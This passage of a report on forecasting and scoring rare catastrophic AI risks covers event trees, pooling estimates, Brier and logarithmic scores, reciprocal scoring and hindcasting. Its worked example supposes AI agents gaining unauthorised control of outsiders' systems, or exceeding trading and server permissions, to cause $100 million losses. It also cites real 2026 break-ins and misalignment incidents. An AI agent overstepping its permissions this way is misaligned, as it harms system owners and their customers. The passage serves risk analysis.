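AIRO also forecasts the total harm from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and cases of misalignment. The total can reach each threshold through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million. At that rate, the worked question's $100 million corresponds to about 45 deaths. These forecasts can't answer the worked question directly, because they add up harm from many incidents and that question requires a single event.

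The institute also asks how the risk depends on AI progress. In September 2026, the models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index six months later was 176. Each model then estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, assuming that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which left a one-in-four chance of a higher score. On average across the ensemble, this assumption multiplied the estimated risk by 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's figures for 2030 rise about twelvefold between slow and rapid progress, but those scenarios differ far more than the six months of somewhat faster progress behind AIRO's factor.

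AIRO puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That leaves 0.46% for the remaining three years and four months, or about 0.14% a year. The models' forecasts therefore also assume that the annual risk will rise to about 14 times its current level. Someone who disagrees with the 0.47% could start by examining the reasons for this rise.

The models are about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, but those questions are about much more common events. The four models come from two companies, were trained on much of the same text, and can find the LEAP experts' estimates online. Agreement among the models, or between the models and the experts, is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately.

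### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Questions about rare outcomes are often easier to answer when they include a condition, such as a particular AI capability. But people may be wrong about whether the condition already holds, as a study of biological risk showed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

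| Condition | Median expert's annual risk | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| Language models reach certain capabilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| Developers adopt safeguards and screening of DNA orders becomes mandatory | 0.4% | 4% |

One of the capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then gave virologists the test for comparison, and *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that language models had already reached that level.

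The experts' 0.3% therefore depended partly on a mistaken belief about existing models. Their own answers implied a risk closer to 1.5%. They might reasonably have disputed that figure, because a test that models pass so much earlier than expected may be less informative about real laboratory work than they had assumed. Anyone who asks a conditional question should check whether the condition is already true.

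### Breaking the outcome into steps

An event tree breaks a rare outcome into a series of conditional questions. It starts with an initiating event, such as a leak in a reactor's cooling system, and branches at each later step, for example on whether a pump works or an operator reacts in time. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of the outcome at its end. A fault tree works backward from the accident to its causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

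The worked question could have a tree like this one, with illustrative numbers:

| Step in 2027 | Chance if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised control of an important system belonging to outsiders | 80% |
| At least one such agent seriously disrupts the system | 25% |
| The disruption spreads to many customers | 50% |
| Losses reach $100 million | 50% |
| **All four steps** | **5%** |

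People can argue about each step separately, and there is better evidence for some steps than for the overall outcome. For example, the eight break-ins of 2026 support a high probability for the first step, and data on ordinary outages could help estimate the last two.

Forecasters often leave out paths to the same outcome. An agent with permission to trade or manage servers could exceed its limits and cause a large loss without breaking into anything. If the missing paths together have a 3% chance, independent of the listed paths, the total rises from 5% to 7.9%. Nobody can list every path, so an estimate from a tree tends to be too low even when the probability of each step is right.

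The Reactor Safety Study may have been too optimistic. It estimated a reactor's chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, when American power reactors had operated for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of at least one such accident by then would have been about 2.5%. A single accident is limited evidence, but it favours a higher estimate.

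Another error is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose the third and fourth steps both depend on how quickly someone notices the problem. Half the time nobody notices quickly, and the disruption then always spreads and costs at least $100 million. When someone notices quickly, neither happens. Each step has a 50% chance on its own, but a large loss is certain once the disruption has spread. The correct total is 80% × 25% × 50%, or 10%, twice the tree's estimate. Dependence can also lower the total, for instance if a dramatic break-in makes every company disconnect its agents.

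A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it, handles this problem better because slow detection can affect both later steps. New test results or incidents can then update every connected part of the estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for such networks, which need many of them. A yes-or-no factor with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with six causes needs 64. For a question with as little data as this one, a short tree with carefully worded conditions is probably enough.

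### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

A tree can only include paths that someone has thought of. To reduce this problem, *Dark Speculation* proposes pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters, while keeping the two groups independent. The separation makes sense because people who have just written a vivid scenario may find it too believable, and underwriters who chose their own scenarios might prefer ones that are easy to price.

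The paper's model for this is an exercise that American insurers already carry out for terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The instructions give the amounts of explosive and caesium, the wind direction and the area of contamination. Insurers then estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. They need these details to work out which customers the bomb would affect.

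But the terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, since under its instructions insurers estimate the size of the loss and not the probability of the attack. The probability is harder to estimate than the loss when nothing similar has happened. Details that make a loss easier to estimate also make the exact scenario less likely, because a bomb on another corner, or on a Wednesday, would be a different event. The underwriters would have to estimate the probability of a range of similar attacks, with the written scenario as one example.

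The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. In the model, the total loss over a period is the sum of losses from a random number of events, each of random size. An analyst who uses only past events leaves out everything else that could happen, and the scenarios add some of it back. The model shows that this can improve the estimate if underwriters price the scenarios reasonably well, but it is still unknown whether they can do so for AI. Even if their probabilities are poor, the scenarios could reveal paths that belong in an event tree.

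### Combining the estimates

Once a forecaster has several estimates of the same probability, the simplest way to combine them is to take the average. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the pooled odds of n estimates are

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

which the forecaster turns back into a probability with o/(1 + o).

| Estimate for the worked question | Probability | Odds |
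|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 1.4% | 0.014 |
| Laplace's rule, counting from late 2022 | 17% | 0.205 |
| Illustrative event tree | 5% | 0.053 |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | **5.1%** | **0.054** |
| **Plain average** | **7.8%** | – |

The geometric mean works well when estimates differ by large factors and are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because these errors cancel. Also, if everyone learns something that doubles the odds, the geometric mean gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, which is generally not true of the average.

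The average is better if the forecaster thinks one of the estimates is right but doesn't know which. If each of the three estimates has a one-in-three chance of being the true probability, the overall chance of the event is their average. An insurer who charged for a 5.1% risk would then lose money on average.

The average also limits the influence of a single very low answer. If someone replaced the 1.4% with one in a million, the average would fall only to 7.3%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.2%. An answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were. Since the wording of a question can change people's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand, the geometric mean is risky unless the forecaster has checked the lowest answers. The median avoids this problem too, but with three estimates it is just the middle one, here 5%.

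For the worked question, the choice of estimates to combine affects the result more than the choice of formula. The 1.4% deserves little weight because its start date of 1956 is too early. Leaving it out raises the geometric mean to 9.4% and the average to 11%. Combining only the event tree's 5% with the earlier 8.4%, which allows for growth in the use of agents, gives about 6.5% by either method. The tree's numbers are only illustrative, so they give little reason to move away from 8%.

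The two estimates from Laplace's rule also use the same fact, that no $100 million loss has happened, so including both counts that fact twice among the three estimates. The effect here is small. Giving the pair the weight of a single estimate leaves the geometric mean at 5.1% and lowers the average to 7.1%. Counting the same evidence twice does much more harm when a forecaster treats agreement between estimates as a reason for greater confidence.

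Suppose three people each start from a 2% chance and then see evidence that doubles the odds, so each now estimates 3.9%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds should be eight times the original, which gives a 14% chance. If they all read about the same break-in, the combined estimate should stay at 3.9%.

Estimates from experts, AI models and event trees may all rely on the eight break-ins of 2026, so a forecaster should write down the cases and assumptions behind each estimate before pooling them. Three estimates that depend on the same break-ins should together get roughly the weight of one.

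## Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who gives 8% on the worked question will know the answer by the end of 2028 and can then score the forecast. With rare events, the obvious scoring methods tend to reward people who never expect the event or who always expect it.

### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

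| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. But that person would have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley correctly forecast 28. The share of correct forecasts is a poor measure here because it depends mostly on the 2,680 cases in which Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred.

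The hit rate H and the false alarm rate F describe the table better. H is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28/51 or 55%. F is the share of quiet cases in which he forecast a tornado, 72/2,752 or 2.6%. F is easy to confuse with the share of his tornado forecasts that were wrong, which was 72%.

In the same year, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. Never forecasting a tornado scores 0 − 0 and always forecasting one scores 1 − 1, so neither strategy shows any skill, while Finley scores 52%. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, also gives his Heidke skill score, which measures how far the number of correct forecasts exceeds what chance would produce. A hundred warnings issued at random would have caught about two tornadoes. On the Heidke scale, that result scores zero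 and a perfect record scores 100%. Finley scores 36%.

Both the Peirce and Heidke scores are worth calculating. CAWCR explains that the Peirce score comes close to the hit rate when events are rare, because the many cases without an event keep the false alarm rate low. Extra false warnings therefore lower the Peirce score only slightly. If Finley had issued 200 more warnings and only five had been right, his Peirce score would have risen from 52% to 55%, but his Heidke score would have fallen from 36% to 16%.

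### Scores that shrink with the event

Both scores have another problem when forecasters use them to compare events of different rarity. Suppose a forecaster issues exactly as many flood warnings as there are floods. Rarer, larger floods are harder to pinpoint, so suppose the hit rate halves each time floods become ten times rarer.

| Share of days with a flood | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Peirce score | Extremal dependence index |
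|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.76% | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.088% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 0.01% | 6.25% | 0.0094% | 0.06 | 0.54 |

By the last row the Peirce score is almost zero, and the Heidke score would be too, even though the forecaster catches one in 16 of the rarest floods and random warnings would catch one in 10,000. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that standard measures for yes-or-no forecasts tend towards trivial values as events become rarer.

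The meteorologists Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson proposed a remedy in 2011, the extremal dependence index,

(ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The extremal dependence index compares how quickly the hit rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F) shrink as events become rarer, instead of subtracting one from the other. Random warnings give H = F and an index of 0, while catching every event gives an index of 1. In the table, the index settles near 0.54 because the hit rate keeps shrinking more slowly than the false alarm rate. Finley's forecasts have an index of 0.72. A related version treats events and non-events symmetrically.

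Calculating the index requires at least one hit and one false alarm, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. The index also applies only to yes-or-no warnings, so someone who forecasts in probabilities has to choose a cutoff for what counts as a warning. It doesn't help with the worked question, which has no past events and whose answer must be a probability.

### Scoring probabilities

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome,

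B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a baseline,

1 − B/B₀,

where B₀ is usually the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. Suppose one of 20 possible accidents happens. A baseline of 5% for each gives a Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster who gave 20% to the accident that happened and 4% to each of the others scores 0.0335, which is a skill of 29%.

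The logarithmic score is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here, too, lower is better. Published scores are not always comparable, since some authors double the Brier score or leave out the minus sign in the logarithmic score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, do both.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The scores differ in how they penalize errors. The table shows the expected scores when the true probability is 1%.

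| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0.0103 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecast of 1% gets the best average score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. But the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 3% on average. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty the first time the event happens, and no later success can offset it.

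### Is the Brier score wrong?

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. His main example is an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% gets an expected score of 0.1000, which is better (lower) than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, while 25% is only somewhat too high. Similarly, a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. He thinks people judge small probabilities by ratios, whereas the Brier score uses differences.

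The usual reply to Jewson is that the Brier score is still proper. In his example a forecast of 10% would beat both of the others, so nobody gains by answering 0% unless they believe it. This is correct but incomplete, because a proper score guarantees only that the true probability does best, and in practice people have to choose between forecasts that are all somewhat wrong.

Which of two wrong forecasts is worse depends on the decisions people base on them. Suppose companies buy protection against an accident when its forecast probability exceeds a cutoff that depends on the price. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 0% misleads companies with cutoffs below 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads those with cutoffs between 10% and 25%. If every cutoff from 0% to 100% is equally common, the forecast of 25% does more harm on average, and the Brier score ranks forecasts by this average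 harm. But protection against a catastrophe is often worth buying at a probability of 1% or less. Companies with cutoffs that low would make the right decision with the 25% forecast and the wrong one with the 0% forecast, so Jewson's objection is strongest for catastrophes, the outcomes that matter most here.

Instead of the Brier score, Jewson recommends likelihood, which is the probability that the forecasts gave to all the observed outcomes together. Likelihood ranks forecasters in the same order as the logarithmic score. Jewson claims that it favours the 25% forecast over the 0% forecast in every sample, but this is true only if the event happens at least once. In a sample without the event, a forecast of 0% has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. If the true probability is 10%, about 35% of samples of ten contain no event. If it is 1 in 1,000, it takes nearly 700 trials to have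 an even chance of seeing one. Until the event happens, both scores rank the forecaster who gave the lowest probability first.

The choice of score therefore matters less for the worked question than one might expect from the argument. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 8% and another gives 1%.

| Outcome | Brier, 8% | Brier, 1% | Logarithmic, 8% | Logarithmic, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
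| No $100 million loss | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| A $100 million loss | 0.846 | 0.980 | 2.53 | 4.61 |

A forecaster who gives a loss an 8% chance each year will score slightly worse than one who says 1% in every year without a loss, and much better in a year with one. In the long run, the 8% forecast has the better average Brier score if the true probability is above 4.5%, and the better average logarithmic score if it is above 3.4%.

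Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. It is also more sensitive to errors in how questions are resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% but the resolver gets 1% of answers wrong, the question has about a 1.1% chance of resolving as yes. Forecasters who believe the true probability is 0.1% would then get the best expected score by reporting 1.1%.

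Some scholars would penalise forecasters more for underestimating the risk of a catastrophe than for overestimating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this because forecasters would then exaggerate the risk. They would rather have forecasters report honestly and let policymakers weigh the harm from each kind of mistake. That seems right, since a government that gets exaggerated forecasts can't know how far to correct them.

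### Mixing rare and common questions

Forecasting tournaments usually average the Brier score over many kinds of questions, which gives very little weight to questions about rare events. Someone who always forecasts the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for a coin flip but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so better forecasts of the rare event can improve the average much less.

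Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance.

| Forecaster | Coin flips | Rare events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect foresight on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Some skill on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The forecaster who foresaw every rare event scores worse than one who had no special knowledge of them. The winner's Brier score of 0.15 takes some skill, since it requires calling the right side with 82% confidence and being right 82% of the time. But 72% confidence and accuracy would have been enough to tie. For events with a chance below 1%, perfect foresight improves the Brier score less than being able to tell a 40% chance from a 60% one.

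The logarithmic score narrows the gap between the two forecasters from 0.026 (0.125 against 0.099) to 0.009 (0.347 against 0.338), but the same forecaster still scores better. Reporting the skill score for rare questions separately works better. The forecaster with perfect foresight then has a skill of 100% on those questions, and the other has none.

Calibration alone can also mislead. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals choose one of themselves as pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred wins. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%. The second set of forecasts is more useful and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

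Even a proper score stops encouraging honesty if only the top forecaster wins a prize. Forecasters in a large field can improve their chances of coming first by treating one uncertain development that affects many answers, such as who wins an election, as if its outcome were certain. Half the people who do this will score badly, but the winner will probably come from the other half. A tournament about AI would have this problem if many answers depended on how fast AI improves. Organisers can reduce it by paying according to score instead of rank.

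### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people often ask who predicted it. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

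Judging forecasters only on disasters that happened gives them a reason to predict disaster all the time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose accidents happen in ten weeks out of 1,000, and one forecaster gives a 1% chance every week while a second gives 90%. In the ten weeks with accidents, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.98 and the second's is 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 1,000 weeks, the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.80.

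The researchers showed the same effect in a simulation where a forecaster with perfect information could predict only a third of the variance in the outcome. They compared that forecaster with one who always predicted the average and one who had the same perfect information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
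|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Deliberate exaggeration | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who exaggerates scores by far the worst overall but the best on extreme cases. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts the extreme cases too, though AI accidents are far less predictable than that.

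Scoring only the extreme outcomes can also mislead in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. The model that forecast growth best over the whole period did worse than a simpler one when the researchers scored only the quarters with very low growth, about a tenth of the total. On the quarters with extreme inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which makes no sense. The paper also describes a study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who found that economists who forecast extreme outcomes well tended to be less accurate overall.

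People who correctly predict a serious AI accident deserve credit only after someone has looked at their other predictions. Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for instance by checking how often an accident followed when someone gave it a 90% chance.

### Giving large events more weight

A forecaster may care more about large losses than small ones. But multiplying each score by a weight that is higher when the outcome is extreme makes a proper score improper, because people would score best by exaggerating the chance of the most heavily weighted outcomes.

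Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by putting the weight on the thresholds in the question and not on the outcome. They apply to forecasts of a quantity, such as the size of a loss. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the loss will be at most z, and y is the actual loss, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the loss was at most z and 0 otherwise. This amounts to calculating a Brier score at every possible threshold and adding them up with weights w(z), chosen in advance. Every case counts, including those where nothing extreme happened.

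For an example with three thresholds, suppose two people forecast the largest loss that an unauthorised agent will cause in 2027, and the loss turns out to be $20 million.

| Loss exceeds | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Happened? | Anna's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| $10 million | 30% | 15% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| $100 million | 8% | 1% | No | 0.0064 | 0.0001 |

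With equal weight on the top two thresholds and none on the lowest, Anna is ahead by 0.50 to 0.72. If all the weight went on the $100 million threshold, as in a yes-or-no question about that amount, Ben would be ahead simply because he gave the lower probability to something that didn't happen. The score would then ignore the evidence from the $20 million loss.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. They tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts, known as the power of a test. In one experiment, the true distribution had a heavy tail, and the two forecasts differed only in how heavy they made it. With 100 observations, the weighted scores picked the better forecast less and less often as the threshold rose, and two of the three picked the worse one more often. Weighting helped in a similar experiment where the true tail was light, but perhaps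 only because these scores favour lighter tails when there are few extreme observations.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little gain from threshold weighting. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, and the unweighted logarithmic score does almost the same thing. Threshold weighting helps show how well someone forecasts large losses, but it can't make up for having few large losses to learn from, and telling two forecasters apart still takes many questions.

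### Paying people to predict each other

None of these scores can be calculated for a forecast about 2100 until 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a substitute for questions whose answers will come too late or never. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and that median. Everyone can learn their score within days.

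If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true one. But other arrangements are also stable. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all research the question and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. If one of them is known to research every question thoroughly, the others have to do the same, as long as they expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with a reputation to protect.

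Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, using questions with checkable answers. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. In a further study, teams of superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers say the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight.

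The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for rare outcomes decades away, where trying harder may not make forecasts more accurate. The paper had also not been peer reviewed.

The method can fail in several ways, and its inventors suggest safeguards for most of them. Friends on opposite teams could agree on an answer, so the organiser should keep team membership secret. Lazy forecasters could copy an obvious number, so everyone should have to contribute to their team's discussion. Forecasters might also withhold information they think only they have. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will. Even then, whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the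 median.

Shared mistakes are harder to prevent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that two teams may agree only because they have the same misconception. If the groups from the 2022 tournament predicted each other's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, two teams of superforecasters would earn prizes for answers near 0.38%, and two teams of experts would earn them for answers near 3%, though at least one of these figures must be badly wrong. Mixed teams would avoid rewarding both answers but might settle on a number in between.

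Squared distance is also a poor measure for small probabilities. If the other team's median is 1%, answers of 0% and 2% earn the same prize. Basing the prize on closeness in log odds would fix this.

### Which score to use

*Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists (JWGFVR), lists methods of checking forecasts by type of forecast. The table does the same for forecasts of rare events.

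| What the forecaster gives | Score to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no warnings | Peirce and Heidke skill scores | Both shrink towards zero as events get rarer |
| Yes-or-no warnings for events of different rarity | Extremal dependence index | Needs at least one hit and one false alarm |
| Probabilities of more than a few percent | Brier skill score, with rare questions separate | Insensitive to the difference between 0% and 1% |
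| Probabilities of a few percent or less | Logarithmic score | One answer of 0%, or one wrongly resolved question, can outweigh everything else |
| The size of a loss | Threshold-weighted score alongside an unweighted one | Favours low forecasts if no large loss has happened |
| An answer that nobody can check for decades | Reciprocal scoring | Rewards shared mistakes |

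## Testing whether a method has skill when few events have happened

Even the right score for a single forecast may not show whether the method behind it is any good. A method has skill if it beats the base rate on events that were not used to build it. Waiting for new rare events takes too long, so most forecasters test methods with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past events made with only the information available before those events.

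### How to run a hindcast

1. Write down the question, the baseline and the score before running anything.
2. Choose a past date and use only what people knew by then. The AI Incident Database adds old cases years later, so a hindcast for 2025 needs the copy that existed at the end of 2024.
3. Make every choice with the cases before that date, including which predictors, lags, analogs and thresholds to use.
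4. Hold out whole events. If one of Anthropic's four break-ins is in the test, the other three have to stay out of the training data, because the same partner built all four set-ups.
5. Forecast the held-out period, and compare the result with a base rate calculated from the same training data.
6. Move the date forward, repeat, and report every version tried.

Forecasters break the third rule most often, usually without noticing. Suppose there have been four accidents, and a forecaster considers 20 useless warning signs, each present half the time. At least one sign will probably have preceded all four accidents by luck. If the forecaster picks that sign and then tests it by leaving out each accident in turn, it will pass all four tests, because the forecaster chose it for preceding all four accidents. If the forecaster instead chose a sign again each time, using only the other three accidents,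 the chosen sign would precede the left-out accident half the time on average, which is no better than chance.

The same mistake can happen when forecasting quantities. If a forecaster compares 40 predictors unrelated to rain with 30 independent years of rainfall, the best predictor will typically have a correlation of about 0.43 with rainfall. If the forecaster keeps that predictor, leaves out one year at a time and refits the line, the squared error will still be about 13% lower than if they had always forecast the average. In years outside the sample, it will be almost a fifth higher. Statisticians call the false improvement artificial skill, and it probably explains part of the disappointment with the Indian monsoon models.

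### The Parkfield earthquake

In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield around 1988, and put the chance that it would come before 1993 at 95%. The six earlier earthquakes had come 21.8 years apart on average, the last in 1966. The Survey filled the area with instruments to record the next one. It came in September 2004, with the expected size and on the expected stretch of the fault, but more than 11 years after the forecast window closed. The instruments picked up no clear warning in the days before.

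A hindcast done in 1985 would have shown the problem. The table applies the simplest version of the method, which adds the average gap between earthquakes so far to the date of the latest one.

| Latest earthquake known | Average gap so far | Next one expected | Next one came | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 24 years | 1905 | 1901 | 4 years early |
| 1901 | 22 years | 1923 | 1922 | 1 year early |
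| 1922 | 21.7 years | 1944 | 1934 | 10 years early |
| 1934 | 19.3 years | 1953 | 1966 | 13 years late |
| 1966 | 21.8 years | 1988 | 2004 | 16 years late |

By 1985 the method had missed its last two earthquakes by 10 and 13 years, so a margin of five years was far too narrow. Bakun and Lindh got that margin by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come about a decade early. Without it, the record looks almost regular, with gaps of 24, 20 and 21 years and then 44, which is twice 22. They made the exception after seeing the whole record, though they may have had physical reasons for it.

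A fair window has to allow for both the scatter of the gaps and the uncertainty in their average. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 7.2 years. With so few, the 95% range for the next gap is

21.8 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5),

or about 22 years either side. The window therefore ran to 2010, and the 2004 earthquake falls inside it. A forecast that wide would have been little use to anyone planning an experiment, but it was all that five gaps could support.

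A fair test would also have compared the official forecast with a rival chosen beforehand. The obvious rival is a constant rate of one earthquake every 21.8 years, which implies about a 30% chance of one between the forecast and the end of 1992. No earthquake occurred in that window. That result had a 70% chance under the constant rate and a 5% chance under the official forecast, so it favours the constant rate by 14 to 1. Seismologists had also picked Parkfield because its record looked unusually regular. This was another choice based on the full record, and some fault will look regular by luck. Testing every fault with a similar record, all named in advance, would have avoided this problem.

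### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose each forecasting question is about an event with a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 1% on every question and another says 3%. The number of questions needed to tell them apart depends on the average difference between their scores and how much that difference varies from question to question.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra penalty for saying 3% when nothing happens | 0.0008 | 0.0204 |
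| Extra penalty for saying 1% when the event happens | 0.0392 | 1.0986 |
| Average advantage of saying 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.0040 | 0.1113 |
| Questions needed | about 400 | about 580 |

The average advantage under the Brier score is 0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392, or 0.0004. The standard deviation is the gap between the two possible results, 0.0392 + 0.0008, times √(0.01 × 0.99). After n questions, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √n. Setting the advantage equal to two standard errors gives

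n = (2 × 0.0040/0.0004)² = 400,

and the same steps with the logarithmic score give about 580.

The logarithmic score needs more questions even though it is more sensitive to small probabilities. When each person gives the same probability on every question, the result under either score depends only on whether the share of questions on which the event happened is above or below a dividing line. That line is 2% for the Brier score and 1.8% for the logarithmic score. Because 1.8% is closer to the true rate of 1%, it takes more questions to show that the rate is below it. If the true rate were 3%, the logarithmic score would need fewer questions than the Brier score, about 840 against 1,160.

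These numbers are optimistic. Four hundred questions will contain four events on average, but there is about a 5% chance of eight or more, in which case the better forecaster does not score better. The advantage also reaches two standard errors only about half the time, and reaching it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many questions. The estimate of 400 also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of 20 that share a year or a supplier, a correlation of 0.1 within each group multiplies the number needed by 2.9, to about 1,150.

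The worked question resolves once a year. If the true probability is 8%, it would take about 240 years for the Brier scores of an 8% forecast and a 1% forecast to differ by two standard errors, and about 140 years for their logarithmic scores. If the true probability is 1%, it would take about 30 years with the Brier score and 70 with the logarithmic score. Validating the 8% forecast this way would take too long, so any test has to use other events instead.

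### What can stand in for the missing events

Smaller events are the most obvious substitutes for rare, large ones. A forecaster could use the same method to predict how many losses caused by AI agents will exceed $1 million, and check within a year or two whether the forecast was roughly right. This tests the method's estimate of the rate, but provides little evidence about the largest losses if they have a different cause.

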